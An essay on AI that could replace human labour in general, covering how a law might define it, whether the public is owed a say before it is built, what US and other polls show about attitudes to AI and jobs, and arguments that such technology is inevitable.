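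A cap might still slow AI down. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability grew 52% as fast as it did among the best models of this kind. If the leading companies' models behaved similarly, which Ivanov is unsure of, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. People would have more time to prepare, but the cap would not keep any particular job out of AI's reach.

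Perplexity is also a poor measure of the fifty narrow systems. One that drives lorries may not predict text at all, so it would have no score. The accounting system could start from a language model within the limit and learn accounting through reinforcement learning.

Kaplan would rather combine several measurements. Faisal lists them as a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. None of them measures employment, but the last could be very relevant to it.

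### Labour replacement as a legal category

Officials can measure FLOP and perplexity and count data centres fairly precisely, but they can learn little from those numbers about who will keep a job. Definitions based on a system's generality or the share of paid work it can do are more closely related to the effect on jobs, but a developer could not be sure in advance whether a new system would meet them.

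A law can use a vague category. Competition authorities use economic judgement to decide whether a company dominates its market, and an AI agency could do the same to decide whether AI was replacing labour in general. But a competition authority can break up a company after finding it dominant, whereas clear evidence that AI was replacing labour in general would come only after it had done so. That would be too late if the change were prohibitively difficult to undo, so I do not expect the category to work as the test for a ban on development.

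Rules on deployment can name the job instead of the machine. A law that requires a human judge applies equally to a general AI and to a narrow one trained only on court cases. However, legislators would need a rule for each occupation, including new ones, and employers could keep one person to sign whatever the machine produced. Rules on ownership can avoid defining general AI altogether. A tax on income from compute would apply whether the work was done by one general AI or fifty narrow ones, and the government would not have to work out whose jobs they had taken.

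For a law that covers development, automated AI research may be the most useful proxy for the ability to replace labour in general. The fifty systems leave people no other work to move into only if somebody can train a new system soon after each new occupation appears, and AI that did AI research could make it possible to do that quickly and cheaply. Casar's narrower ban and Kaplan's last measurement both concern this ability, though the usual worry about it is loss of control. A rule against automated AI research would still not cover a company whose human engineers could train new systems quickly, or a general model that could already learn new jobs unaided.

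Replacing labour is therefore more useful as a reason for a law on AI development than as a definition of what the law forbids. The reason would still affect what the law required. If a legislature banned superintelligence only because it might be unsafe, proof of safety would be enough to lift the ban. If the legislature also wanted to protect people who live by their work, it could require evidence that they would have a secure income and keep their political power before lifting the ban.

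## Whether the public is owed a say

AT&T decided to install mechanical telephone exchanges without a public vote, investors paid for them, and customers went on making calls. Most technologies spread this way, through the separate decisions of people who buy, invest and hire. In *Democracy and Technology* (1995), Richard Sclove called this "the tacit politics of the economic marketplace". People who think the public should have a say before anyone builds universal labour-replacing AI have to explain why this technology should be an exception.

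### The say people have in a market

Buying and selling already gives people some say. In *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle*, Christiano (2024) argues that people shape their society by making agreements, much as they do by voting. Taking a job is a much smaller decision than an election, but the person taking it has far more influence over the outcome than a single voter has. If everyone can make agreements on fair terms, many decisions don't need a vote.

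Fair terms require that people can find out what is in their interest and have roughly equal opportunities to refuse a deal. Bargaining power depends on how each side would fare without an agreement. If a café and a barista can't agree, the café loses sales and the barista loses pay, so each has a reason to offer the other something. With universal AI, an employer would lose nothing if a worker refused its terms. Bargaining normally gives people enough say to make a vote unnecessary, but most would then lose much of that say unless they owned enough capital to bargain with.

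They have even less say over whether anyone builds the AI. A nurse can refuse to pay for a chatbot, but has no agreement with the company that makes it and so can't stop the company from training the next model.

That is a reason to give people some other kind of say, which could be any of three rights. A right to be consulted entitles the public to a hearing and an answer, but the company or the government still decides. Under a right to approve, nobody may build the AI until the public agrees, while under a right to forbid, developers may go ahead unless the public stops them. The last two differ when the public is silent or divided. Suppose that 60% of voters want the AI and that any decision needs a two-thirds majority. Developers may then build it under a right to forbid but not under a right to approve.

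### Being affected

The all-affected principle is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a part in making it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, traces it to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all". The argument for a public say adds the premises that building universal AI would affect nearly everyone and that the principle applies to private companies as well as governments.

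Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, illustrate the last premise with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*. A billionaire in Texas shoots sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, which gives some places a milder climate and others worse storms. The billionaire holds no public office, but people in the path of the storms have as much reason to want a say as they would if a government had done it. A company whose product ended paid work would be in a similar position to the billionaire.

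The principle itself is harder to defend. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that nobody can tell who is affected by a decision until they know what the decision is. Suppose a city votes on a dam that would flood a village outside its borders. The villagers are affected, and so have a claim to vote, only if the city approves the dam, which means that who should vote depends on the result of the vote.

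Goodin concludes that the principle has to cover everyone whom any decision might affect, including decisions not yet on the agenda. Ideally, this would mean giving "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle then can't serve its original purpose of determining who belongs in which electorate.

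This problem matters less for universal AI, because the decision would affect nearly everyone either way. Building the AI would change how people live, and not building it would deprive them of whatever wealth and medicine it would have brought.

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised another well-known objection. If several people want to marry the same person, the decision affects all of them deeply, but the rejected suitors should not get a vote on the wedding. Warren replies that the principle should protect only fundamental interests, which he identifies as self-determination and self-development. Letting the suitors vote would violate self-determination. Paid work matters for both interests, since it gives most adults their income and much of their opportunity to use their abilities. But a shopkeeper ruined by a new supermarket suffers the same kind of loss, and can usually only object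 to the planning application.

In *Defining the demos*, Saunders would limit what a group may do to outsiders instead of giving a vote to everyone it affects. For AI, this might mean that companies could automate all work as long as they left nobody worse off. The people they replaced could then claim an income, but they would have no claim to a say in whether their work was automated.

Goodin himself adds, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), that the principle determines only who should vote on matters that should be put to a vote. Another principle has to determine which matters those are. Being affected is therefore a good reason to give people a right to be consulted, but not enough to give them a right to approve or forbid. Fung and Gray quote the philosopher Carol Gould, who would give affected outsiders democratic input even where they don't get "fully equal participation rights".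 Consultation can still have real force. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that the institution in charge should have to consider the public's proposals, respond to them, and either adopt them or justify doing something else.

### Changing the basic terms of social life

A more demanding argument is that in a democracy, nobody may change the basic terms on which people live together unless those people consent. On this view, some technologies change those terms as much as a law does, and universal AI would be one of them.

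The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that technological innovations are "similar to legislative acts or political foundings" because they create a framework for public order that lasts for generations. Winner was writing about fairly ordinary technologies, such as transit systems, water projects and industrial machinery, whose design can affect who has power over whom. Sclove (1994), in *Democratizing Technology*, describes how disabled people changed such a design by lobbying for public transport that accommodated wheelchairs, which some had claimed was impossible.

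Unlike a law, though, a technology carries no penalty for people who don't adopt it. Nobody was punished for not having a telephone. Some theorists therefore prefer the all-subjected principle, which gives people a say only over rules that someone can force them to obey. On that view, a company that merely sells AI services might not owe the public a say.

Warren objects that this leaves out many of the forces that now shape people's lives, including some that even powerful states don't control. Few people could live without an income, so those whose work nobody would buy could not opt out of the change the way they could choose to live without a telephone. The state would also be using force, because its courts and police would protect the owners' claim to the machines and everything the machines produced, and everyone else would have to obey.

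Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, argue that philosophers of technology have focused too much on single artefacts and their immediate effects. Studying each of the fifty narrow systems alone would miss that together they would change the basic terms of social life, even though no single one would.

In *AGI and Democracy* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal apply the idea of consent directly to AGI, which they define as a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the median human. They complain that public debate has been about guardrails for developing AGI, when people should first decide whether they want it at all. They call it "self-evidently undemocratic" for a few companies to pursue AGI on their own. This isn't quite self-evident, since companies have often changed society without a vote.

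They have a stronger argument about government. Governing consists largely of designing, applying and enforcing rules, and a system that was better than most people at every cognitive task would probably be better at these too. Schools, workplaces and public agencies would be tempted to give it this work, and might later let it choose their priorities as well. People could keep formal authority, but decades of experience with automation suggest that people who only watch a machine respond poorly when something goes wrong. A company could therefore change who governs a country even if its system was safe and did what people asked.

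If that is right, the public should have a right to approve the decision. A country doesn't adopt a new constitution just because nobody objected. Goodin (2011) argues in *Democratically Binding* that decisions this big can even justify requiring more than a simple majority.

Consulting people would not be enough. As Lazar and Pascal write, "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control". Whoever asks for the input decides which questions are open. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about a thousand Americans to propose principles for an AI's constitution, and researchers trained a model on the result. The participants could say how an AI should behave, but not whether anyone should build it. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) counts the exercise as evidence that public input works, but argues that only public institutions can give such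 principles democratic authority. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* objects that OpenAI and Anthropic have never asked the public whether it wants their chatbots, and cites an earlier promise that people would "elect representatives to a new governance board".

### Binding later voters

In a democracy, each electorate can undo what the last one did. Goodin argues that a majority therefore may not bind a future sovereign people, because each generation should be free, in practice as well as legally, to make its own laws. He compares this to John Stuart Mill's argument that respecting people's choices is no reason to let them sell themselves into slavery, because that choice would end all their later ones. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) similarly treats consent as something that must be ongoing and that people must be able to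 withdraw.

So if universal AI left later voters unable to correct the decision to build it, the people who made that decision would be taking away those voters' power to govern themselves, which they had no right to do. Even if the knowledge of how to build the AI lasted and people came to depend on it, later voters could still ban it or switch it off, however hard that was. They would stop governing themselves only if they could no longer make the people who control the AI obey them. This argument for giving the public a say therefore depends on the claim that people would lose their political leverage.

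If people would lose that leverage, a vote would not be enough to justify building the AI. A majority that gave away its successors' power would wrong them as much as a company that built the AI without asking anyone. Irreversibility is therefore a better argument for a right to forbid the AI than for a right to approve it. Today's voters can forbid it and leave later voters free to reverse the decision, but they may not be able to approve it without taking that freedom away. For the same reason, they shouldn't pass a ban that their successors can't repeal.

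### The car and the internet

Hardly anyone thinks the public should have voted on the car or the internet before people were allowed to build them, so we can test the three grounds by asking whether they would have required such votes.

| Ground | Does the technology have to be broad? | Does it have to be irreversible? | Would it have covered the car and the internet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are affected | Yes, for the whole public to have a claim | No | Yes |
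| It changes the basic terms of social life | Yes | No, but the change has to last | Probably |
| Later voters could not correct it | No | Yes | No |

Cars affected even people who never drove. Sclove thinks the noise and danger of cars, along with television and air conditioning, reduced outdoor gatherings among neighbours. The internet changed how most people work, shop and get their news. Someone who believes people are entitled to approve technologies that affect them should therefore think the public was owed a vote on cars and the internet.

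The same reasoning would cover much narrower AI. *The Right to AI* (2025) appeals to democratic legitimacy, among other grounds, to argue that citizens should have a say over systems that influence who gets a loan or a university place. Avoiding a vote on every piece of software requires some threshold for how much a system matters, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends one.

The public got a large say over the car, but only after people had started driving. Governments introduced licences and speed limits, and some cities later closed streets to traffic. They could do this because drivers and pedestrians still had votes and the country still needed their work.

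A technology can take power from later voters even if it does only one job. An army of robots that obeyed one person might be useless for anything else and still make elections meaningless. Universal AI is unusual because it might take power from voters while also changing how nearly everyone lives. The case for treating it as an exception is strongest when it rests on both effects. A change to the basic terms of social life gives the whole public a claim to a say, and people can't wait and correct the decision later, as they did with the car, if they have lost the power to do so.

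### Whether users have already consented, and whether voters know enough

Widespread use of AI doesn't show that the public has agreed to it. A translator may use AI because other translators do and clients won't pay for slower work. By Christiano's standard, that is weak evidence of consent, because the translator can't refuse without losing their livelihood. Even people who use AI freely have agreed only to what they are using, so someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe hasn't agreed to a machine that can do every job. People who never use AI could also lose their jobs to it. Still, people's use of these tools suggests that they value them, so the public might approve more AI than its critics expect.

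A person doesn't need to understand how AI works to have a view on living in a society that doesn't need anyone's work. This is a reply to another complaint, that voters know too little about AI to decide. Sclove describes a panel of ordinary Danes who spent several days questioning experts about genetic engineering in animals. They concluded that it would be "entirely unacceptable" to engineer new pets, but ethical to use the same methods to develop a cancer treatment. They didn't need to be geneticists to make that distinction.

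Experts can also misjudge what the public will accept. According to Sclove, the agricultural company Monsanto spent $300 million on a hormone that makes cows produce more milk and then faced years of opposition that it could have foreseen by asking people first.

This answers only part of the complaint, because the choice also depends on forecasts. People need some idea of whether wages would collapse and whether governments would still listen to them. A few days of expert hearings may not settle these questions, since the experts disagree. That is a reason to give voters time and good information before they decide, but not a reason to leave the decision to AI companies, which don't know the answers either.

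### Cures, inventors and displaced workers

The most serious objection is that a majority could use its say to harm a minority. Suppose universal AI would soon lead to a cure for a fatal disease, and 70% of voters are healthy and want to keep their jobs. If they forbid the AI, some of the other 30% will die.

Goodin's own account of democracy makes this a serious problem. He argues that the reasons for counting votes are also reasons to protect everyone's life, liberty and property, so there are some things no majority may do. Protecting life doesn't always require providing every treatment, and societies often accept some deaths in exchange for other benefits, such as faster travel. But a majority that knowingly blocked a cure would need a better reason than preferring its present way of life.

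The loss of political power would be a better reason, because the sick would lose that too. Even so, a right to forbid should have limits. The majority could forbid universal AI while allowing narrower medical systems and paying for much more research. Goodin (2007) suggests that when people can't vote on what affects them, they could at least receive compensation. The same idea could apply to an outvoted minority, though no payment compensates someone for dying. If Barnett and colleagues are right that the cures depend on automating the whole economy, the conflict remains.

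Inventors have a weaker complaint. People should be free to study and experiment, but that freedom has never included a right to sell every invention or use it on others. A chemist who discovers a drug still needs approval to sell it. Lazar and Pascal also mention human cloning, which societies have slowed or stopped. Like these restrictions, a rule that kept machines from replacing everyone would limit what companies could do with their ideas. A ban on development would restrict research too, so it would need a stronger justification.

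Displaced workers, such as handloom weavers and telephone operators, have never held a veto over the technology that replaced them. In a survey by the British think tank IPPR, half of workers said they have no say in decisions about AI at work. But this doesn't prove that nobody owed these workers a say. Most British men couldn't vote when the power loom arrived, and few people today would say they had no right to.

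Still, a good reason not to give the weavers a veto was that they could have denied cheap cloth to everyone else. With AI that could replace human labour in general, the workers and the public are mostly the same people, so a public vote would not let one trade protect itself by denying a benefit to everyone else.

That reply works less well if AI replaces one trade at a time. Accountants might lose their work one year and lorry drivers the next, and each time most voters would get a cheaper service and keep their own jobs. A majority could approve every step but still oppose the final result. To avoid this, the public would need a say over the overall outcome while most people still had work to bargain with.

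### Elected governments

Elected governments already speak for the public, so the public can have a say without a referendum. Lazar and Pascal accept that people can govern through their representatives. If a legislature openly debated universal AI and voted to allow it, that could count as public approval.

The case is different when a legislature has never voted on AGI. The US Congress can already ban a technology, so in that sense the American public has a right to forbid AGI, and Sanders and Casar are trying to get Congress to use that right. But if the public has a right to approve AGI, Congress's silence isn't enough. Electing representatives doesn't count as approval either, because people choose them for many reasons. Someone who voted for a party because of its health policy has not endorsed any view it may have of AGI.

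Sclove reported in 1994 that three groups dominated American technology policy: the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories, elite academic scientists, and business. That is a reason not to assume that government decisions reflect what the public wants, though the evidence is too old to show who influences AI policy now.

### Other countries and later generations

Voters in one country can't speak for the world. Fung and Gray retell Dahl's story about a friend in Latin America who said, half-seriously, that people there should be allowed to vote in American elections because the results affected them so much. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and if they approved universal AI, people elsewhere could lose their work without having been asked.

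A refusal affects other countries less than an approval does. It may delay cures they would have wanted, but it leaves them free to develop the AI themselves. A country therefore has a better claim to forbid universal AI within its borders, whether or not the ban would achieve much, than to approve it on everyone's behalf. For decisions that affect the whole world, Goodin proposes a higher tier of government with limited powers, in which everyone has a vote. No such government exists, but Warren argues that people can create institutions where they are missing. He counts the Paris climate agreement as a step in that direction.

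Later generations can't vote. Arrhenius (2015), in *Democracy for the 21th Century*, calls this democracy's "presentist bias". Parents can look after their children's interests fairly well, but Goodin doubts that people can do the same for the distant future. If everyone has two children and a generation lasts 30 years, a person alive today will have about a thousand descendants in the generation living in 300 years. (Goodin gives 256, which is the number after eight generations, not ten.) Each of those descendants will have about a thousand ancestors in today's generation, so no one today has much reason to feel specially responsible for them.

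Goodin would therefore protect future people through law, perhaps with a commissioner who could challenge decisions that violated the state's duties to them. Such a commissioner would have good reason to oppose any step that took away later voters' power to govern themselves. But future people will also want good health and high incomes, so the commissioner could not simply recommend refusing the technology for ever.

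## What people say when they are asked

Most Americans would not want a world without work, even if it came about in the way AI companies hope. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults, about the futures that the companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 65% opposed a world without work, 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure. A similar share, 23%, favoured the United States taking over Greenland in a Pew poll.

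Most respondents also disliked the idea of AI in charge. In the same survey, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% had a negative view of a future run by AI, and 72% opposed legal rights for AI. A smaller majority, 59%, rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist.

Teslo calls these answers a rejection of "AI gone right", because the questions described hopeful futures, not disasters. The answers suggest that proving AI safe would not end people's opposition to it.

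The reasons people object are less clear. Teslo thinks most of them sense that they would lose the leverage their work now gives them, even if they have no name for it. The percentages can't confirm this, because people who object might equally fear poverty, boredom or a loss of status.

An earlier Blue Rose survey asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports strong support for the view that jobs give people dignity and purpose. Young people and non-voters were keener than others on being free to pursue their own interests, but even among them fewer than 30% considered this a good thing. More people wanted the government to guarantee jobs than to pay everyone a basic income. The most popular answer about ownership was that every citizen should own an equal share of the robots and AI systems.

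A guaranteed job could give someone a purpose but not much power, since a strike wouldn't harm the government if machines could do the work.

Some respondents may not have imagined a world without work. In April 2026, Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* asked registered voters what people should do for a living, and for a sense of purpose, if AI keeps doing more of the work. Nearly 1,000 answered in their own words. Many named care work or skilled trades, which they expected people to keep doing, and others questioned whether earned income should remain so important. Someone who answers "become a plumber" is thinking of AI that leaves other jobs for people. Some of the 65% may likewise have pictured being unemployed while everyone else still had a job.

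ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by a think tank that generally favours new technology, attacks an earlier Blue Rose Research report, *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), as a messaging document for the Democratic Party. According to ITIF, the report's last slide says the aim was to find the rhetoric that most "increases support for Democrats". Some of Blue Rose's wording does steer people. One question, quoted in Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find*, asked people to choose between help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for technology companies, even if those let the companies "profit while eliminating jobs in the US". Nearly 60% chose help for the workers, but only the incentives came with a stated drawback. This is a reason to treat the exact percentages with care, but it is unlikely to explain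 away a result of 65% to 20%, especially as pollsters without ties to a party also find Americans wary of AI.

### Stopping AI or slowing it down

According to Teslo, 58% would push a button to stop AI from advancing. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll, found that Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it. Other pollsters framed the choice differently. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence, defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the results of a late September AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140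 adults about the pace of AI.

Two polls mentioned a possible drawback of going slowly with AI. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) mentioned delayed breakthroughs, and Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, mentioned competition from countries like China.

| Source | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teslo | Pushing a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% would push it |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options for AI companies | 30% stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
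| Mousicos | Companies building superintelligence | 58% oppose it |
| Labow | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast; 8% too slow |
| Axios | Slowly, even if that delays breakthroughs, or quickly, despite mistakes | 77% slowly; 23% quickly |
| Balara | Carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 carefully; 2 in 10 rapidly |

The button offers no way to slow AI down, so someone who wants that has to either stop it or let it carry on. If everyone who chose "stop" in the Quinnipiac poll would also push the button, the other 28 percentage points could come from about 60% of the people who chose "slow down". The comparison is rough because the two polls had different samples, but it shows that their results can both be right.

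In Blue Rose's figures, 58% would push a button to stop AI from advancing, but only 45% wanted no superintelligent agents at all. At least 13% of respondents would therefore push the button without having ruled out superintelligence, and some of them may want a delay rather than a permanent stop.

A button in a survey also works at once and costs nothing. A real ban would need inspectors and penalties, and companies in other countries might continue anyway. People who would push the button might vote against a law that let officials search data centres.

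The polls also cover different technologies. A person can oppose superintelligence and still want better chatbots. In Britain, nearly half of adults would eliminate generative AI entirely (Hale, 2026, *Nearly half of us wish we could just click our fingers*), which would mean giving up tools people already use. None of these questions was about AI that could do all paid work. Blue Rose's question about a world without work comes closest, but it describes a result that some people might hope to avoid even if such AI were built.

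Most people still choose caution when pollsters mention a drawback. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and only 9% were opposed. In the same poll, 81% considered safety more important than staying at the forefront of innovation, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). But pollsters describe the drawbacks vaguely, and "delayed breakthroughs" sounds milder than a sick relative dying before a cure arrives, which is the kind of loss Bostrom has in mind. Under the careful option in the Axios poll, companies would also get AI right the first time, which nobody can guarantee.

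Saying that AI is developing too fast commits a person to even less, since they could want anything from a few more safety tests to a permanent ban. In the AP-NORC poll, which had a margin of error of 2.9 points, 64% of respondents said AI is developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from February, reported almost the same share, 63%, though 16% of its respondents said they were not sure.

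### Growth without jobs

Americans tend to expect AI to speed up economic growth without creating more jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the first results of a monthly index by Axios and the research firm CivicScience, based on an online poll of more than 7,300 adults in October. Overall sentiment was 41.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. People who expected AI to bring faster economic growth outnumbered those who didn't by 10 percentage points, but pessimists led by about 30 points on whether it would create more jobs. These beliefs are compatible, since output keeps growing after wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations.

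In a poll by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly eight in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade and only 6% expected it to increase them, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that six in ten people in Britain think AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates, and one in five think it will cause civil unrest. Although these polls measure people's fears well, they are poor evidence of what will happen to employment.

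Many people also think governments should put workers ahead of technological progress. In further results from the AP-NORC poll, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect the country's workers. The same share said this about keeping AI under human control, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China.

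A survey of 11 countries, including South Korea, bears more directly on the difference between universal AI and earlier machines. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports how people responded to different accounts of what AI might do to employment. Demand for strict rules on AI at work was highest when the account described firms cutting jobs without extra profit, and fell sharply when it included new jobs alongside the losses. This was true across the political spectrum, though people on the left wanted stricter rules overall.

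People seem to care whether automation leaves them other work, which is a premise of the argument about universal AI. But their support for strict rules was also weaker when firms profited from cutting jobs, and a machine that could do everything might be extremely profitable. The survey dates from spring 2024, before AI agents could complete whole projects.

People outside the West are also concerned about AI. Around 60% of people in both South Korea and Italy wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support was highest in the United Kingdom, at more than 80%.

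### Help for people who lose their jobs

Americans support many ways of helping workers whom AI displaces. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports on 79 economic policies that a policy group tested with Blue Rose. Respondents read very short arguments for and against a policy, then had to choose between supporting and opposing it. More respondents supported than opposed 61 of the policies, and the 12 most popular led by at least 40 percentage points.

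Policies on the labour market and training were the most popular, and people strongly supported retraining. But universal AI would leave few jobs to train for. CSAIP warns that a popular policy may not match the scale of the disruption.

People may also have been judging familiar economic ideas more than AI. CSAIP reports majority support for 31 of the 48 policies that mentioned AI. If it counted majorities in the same way throughout, 30 of the 31 policies that did not mention AI also had majority support. The survey gives a fairly good idea of which policies a politician could defend, but it did not cover whether anyone should build the AI.

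### What a politician's speech does to opinion

People have strong views about AI and jobs without knowing much about the technology. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Even with a small payment for correct answers, only 24% knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction, fewer than if everyone had guessed at random among the three possible answers. Yet 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

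Battiston and colleagues included an experiment in the survey and registered their plan for it in advance. They randomly divided people into four groups. One group read no statement, and the other three each read a statement by a different invented politician. An optimist promised higher productivity and new jobs, a pessimist warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, and a third politician combined both views and stressed that the future was uncertain. Readers had to answer questions about the statement before they could continue.

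The pessimistic statement raised demand for political intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the mixed one raised it by 4, while the optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6. These effects are modest. A 6.7-point shift could decide a close vote but would not overturn the 65% majority against a world without work. A real campaign might persuade more people, though, because it would repeat its message many times.

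When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, they found no remaining difference between the groups. They note that in earlier research, information had longer-lasting effects than messages of this kind. They also cite an experiment in which Anelli and co-authors showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos changed workers' support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not their support for ordinary redistribution.

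Battiston and colleagues also offered people a choice of three petitions on Change.org. Almost 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. The survey company allowed the link only at the end, when people may have been tired, so the gap may exaggerate how little they cared. Still, telling a pollster you would push a button to stop AI takes even less effort than promising to sign a petition.

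None of the statements made people more willing to sign, and the optimistic and mixed ones made them slightly less willing. Of those who signed, 52% chose the mixed petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Politicians looking for angry supporters may therefore have had little reason to campaign on AI in 2024, before the warnings and incidents of 2026.

### Laws

Laws could turn public opinion into rules that bind every company in a country. The European Union has partly done this with its AI Act, in force since 2024, which bans certain uses of AI and imposes duties on the developers of the most powerful models. But the Act does not stop anyone from building AI that replaces workers.

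Mousicos reported at the end of October 2026 that the United States had passed no federal AI law. In November, the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) described two possible alliances. Progressive Democrats could join populist Republicans to slow the development of AI, or more pragmatic members of both parties could work together to speed up its use. The proposed bans on superintelligence and new data centres have so far not taken effect.

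Two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI and 12% want less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans want more. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

But Navigator Research also found that people ranked AI below problems such as inflation. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Battiston and colleagues add that parties find it hard to take a position when they don't know who will gain or lose from the technology. A legislature can therefore ignore a large majority for years if few people base their votes on the issue.

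### Referendums

A referendum would let people vote on AI separately from the rest of a party's platform, and the government would have to carry out the result if the law made it binding. No country appears to have held a national referendum on whether to build AI that could replace human labour.

The wording of a proposal could decide whether it wins a public vote. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% chose to stop AI and 47% chose to slow it down. A proposal to "stop or slow" AI might win easily, with up to 77%. A proposal only to stop it would need support from more than two-fifths of the people who would rather slow it down to reach a majority.

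Voters could instead decide first whether to restrict AI, and then choose between a pause, a slower pace and a ban. They would still need an agreed definition of the AI the vote covers, which legislators have found hard to write.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot, usually so that their ages, backgrounds and home regions resemble the population's. They hear from and question experts, discuss the subject and vote on recommendations. Members of an assembly on universal AI could learn how economists disagree about wages and ask about the assumptions behind each forecast, which nobody can do in a ten-minute survey. Few people in Battiston and colleagues' survey knew how a chatbot works, so the extra time could make a real difference.

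In 2024 Belgium, then holding the EU Council presidency, convened 60 randomly selected people to discuss AI in Europe. They produced recommendations, but no government had to follow them, which is the usual weakness of such assemblies. A few dozen people can work out what the public might think with more time and information, but they can't consent on behalf of millions of others. The organisers also choose the experts and the question. A government could partly address these problems by promising in advance to put the recommendations to a vote in parliament or a referendum.

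### Consultations by AI companies

AI companies can ask the public directly and act on the answers immediately. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published its first Public Record survey, which reached Americans who don't use AI as well as those who do. Respondents agreed on most questions regardless of party, region or education. They wanted the benefits of AI, worried about the disruption it might cause and expected its developers to take responsibility. Anthropic had also interviewed 81,000 users of its Claude models around the world, but people who already use a product are a poor guide to what others think of it.

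The 2023 consultation on an AI's constitution went further because researchers trained a model on the participants' principles, but the participants could not require Anthropic to use those principles in the models it sold.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so many people might doubt a consultation that came out in a company's favour. A company could make its promise more credible by agreeing beforehand not to train a universal system without public approval, and giving an outside body the legal power to enforce that agreement.

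## Whether a society could decline such a technology

A country could vote against AI that could replace human labour in general and still end up with it. If a company abroad built the AI, employers at home might have to use it or lose customers to firms that did. Asking the public has little point unless the public can get what it chooses, and some people in the AI industry think it can't.

Declining a technology can mean preventing it permanently or only delaying it. A society can also shape a technology by changing what companies build, who owns it or where people use it. These options differ greatly in difficulty. A group of countries might delay universal AI for twenty years even if nobody could prevent it permanently.

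### The case for inevitability

Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI companies train their models. *The future of AI is already written*, by Mechanize's founders, Barnett and colleagues, compares civilisation to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

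Barnett and colleagues also infer from societies that developed separately that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. When Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army, much as Spain did, although the two peoples had had no contact for more than 10,000 years.

Bans have often failed too. Besides British machinery and American encryption, they mention the Catholic monarchies that censored the printing press but could not contain Protestantism. They accept that countries can do without nuclear power, but say this is possible only because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread.

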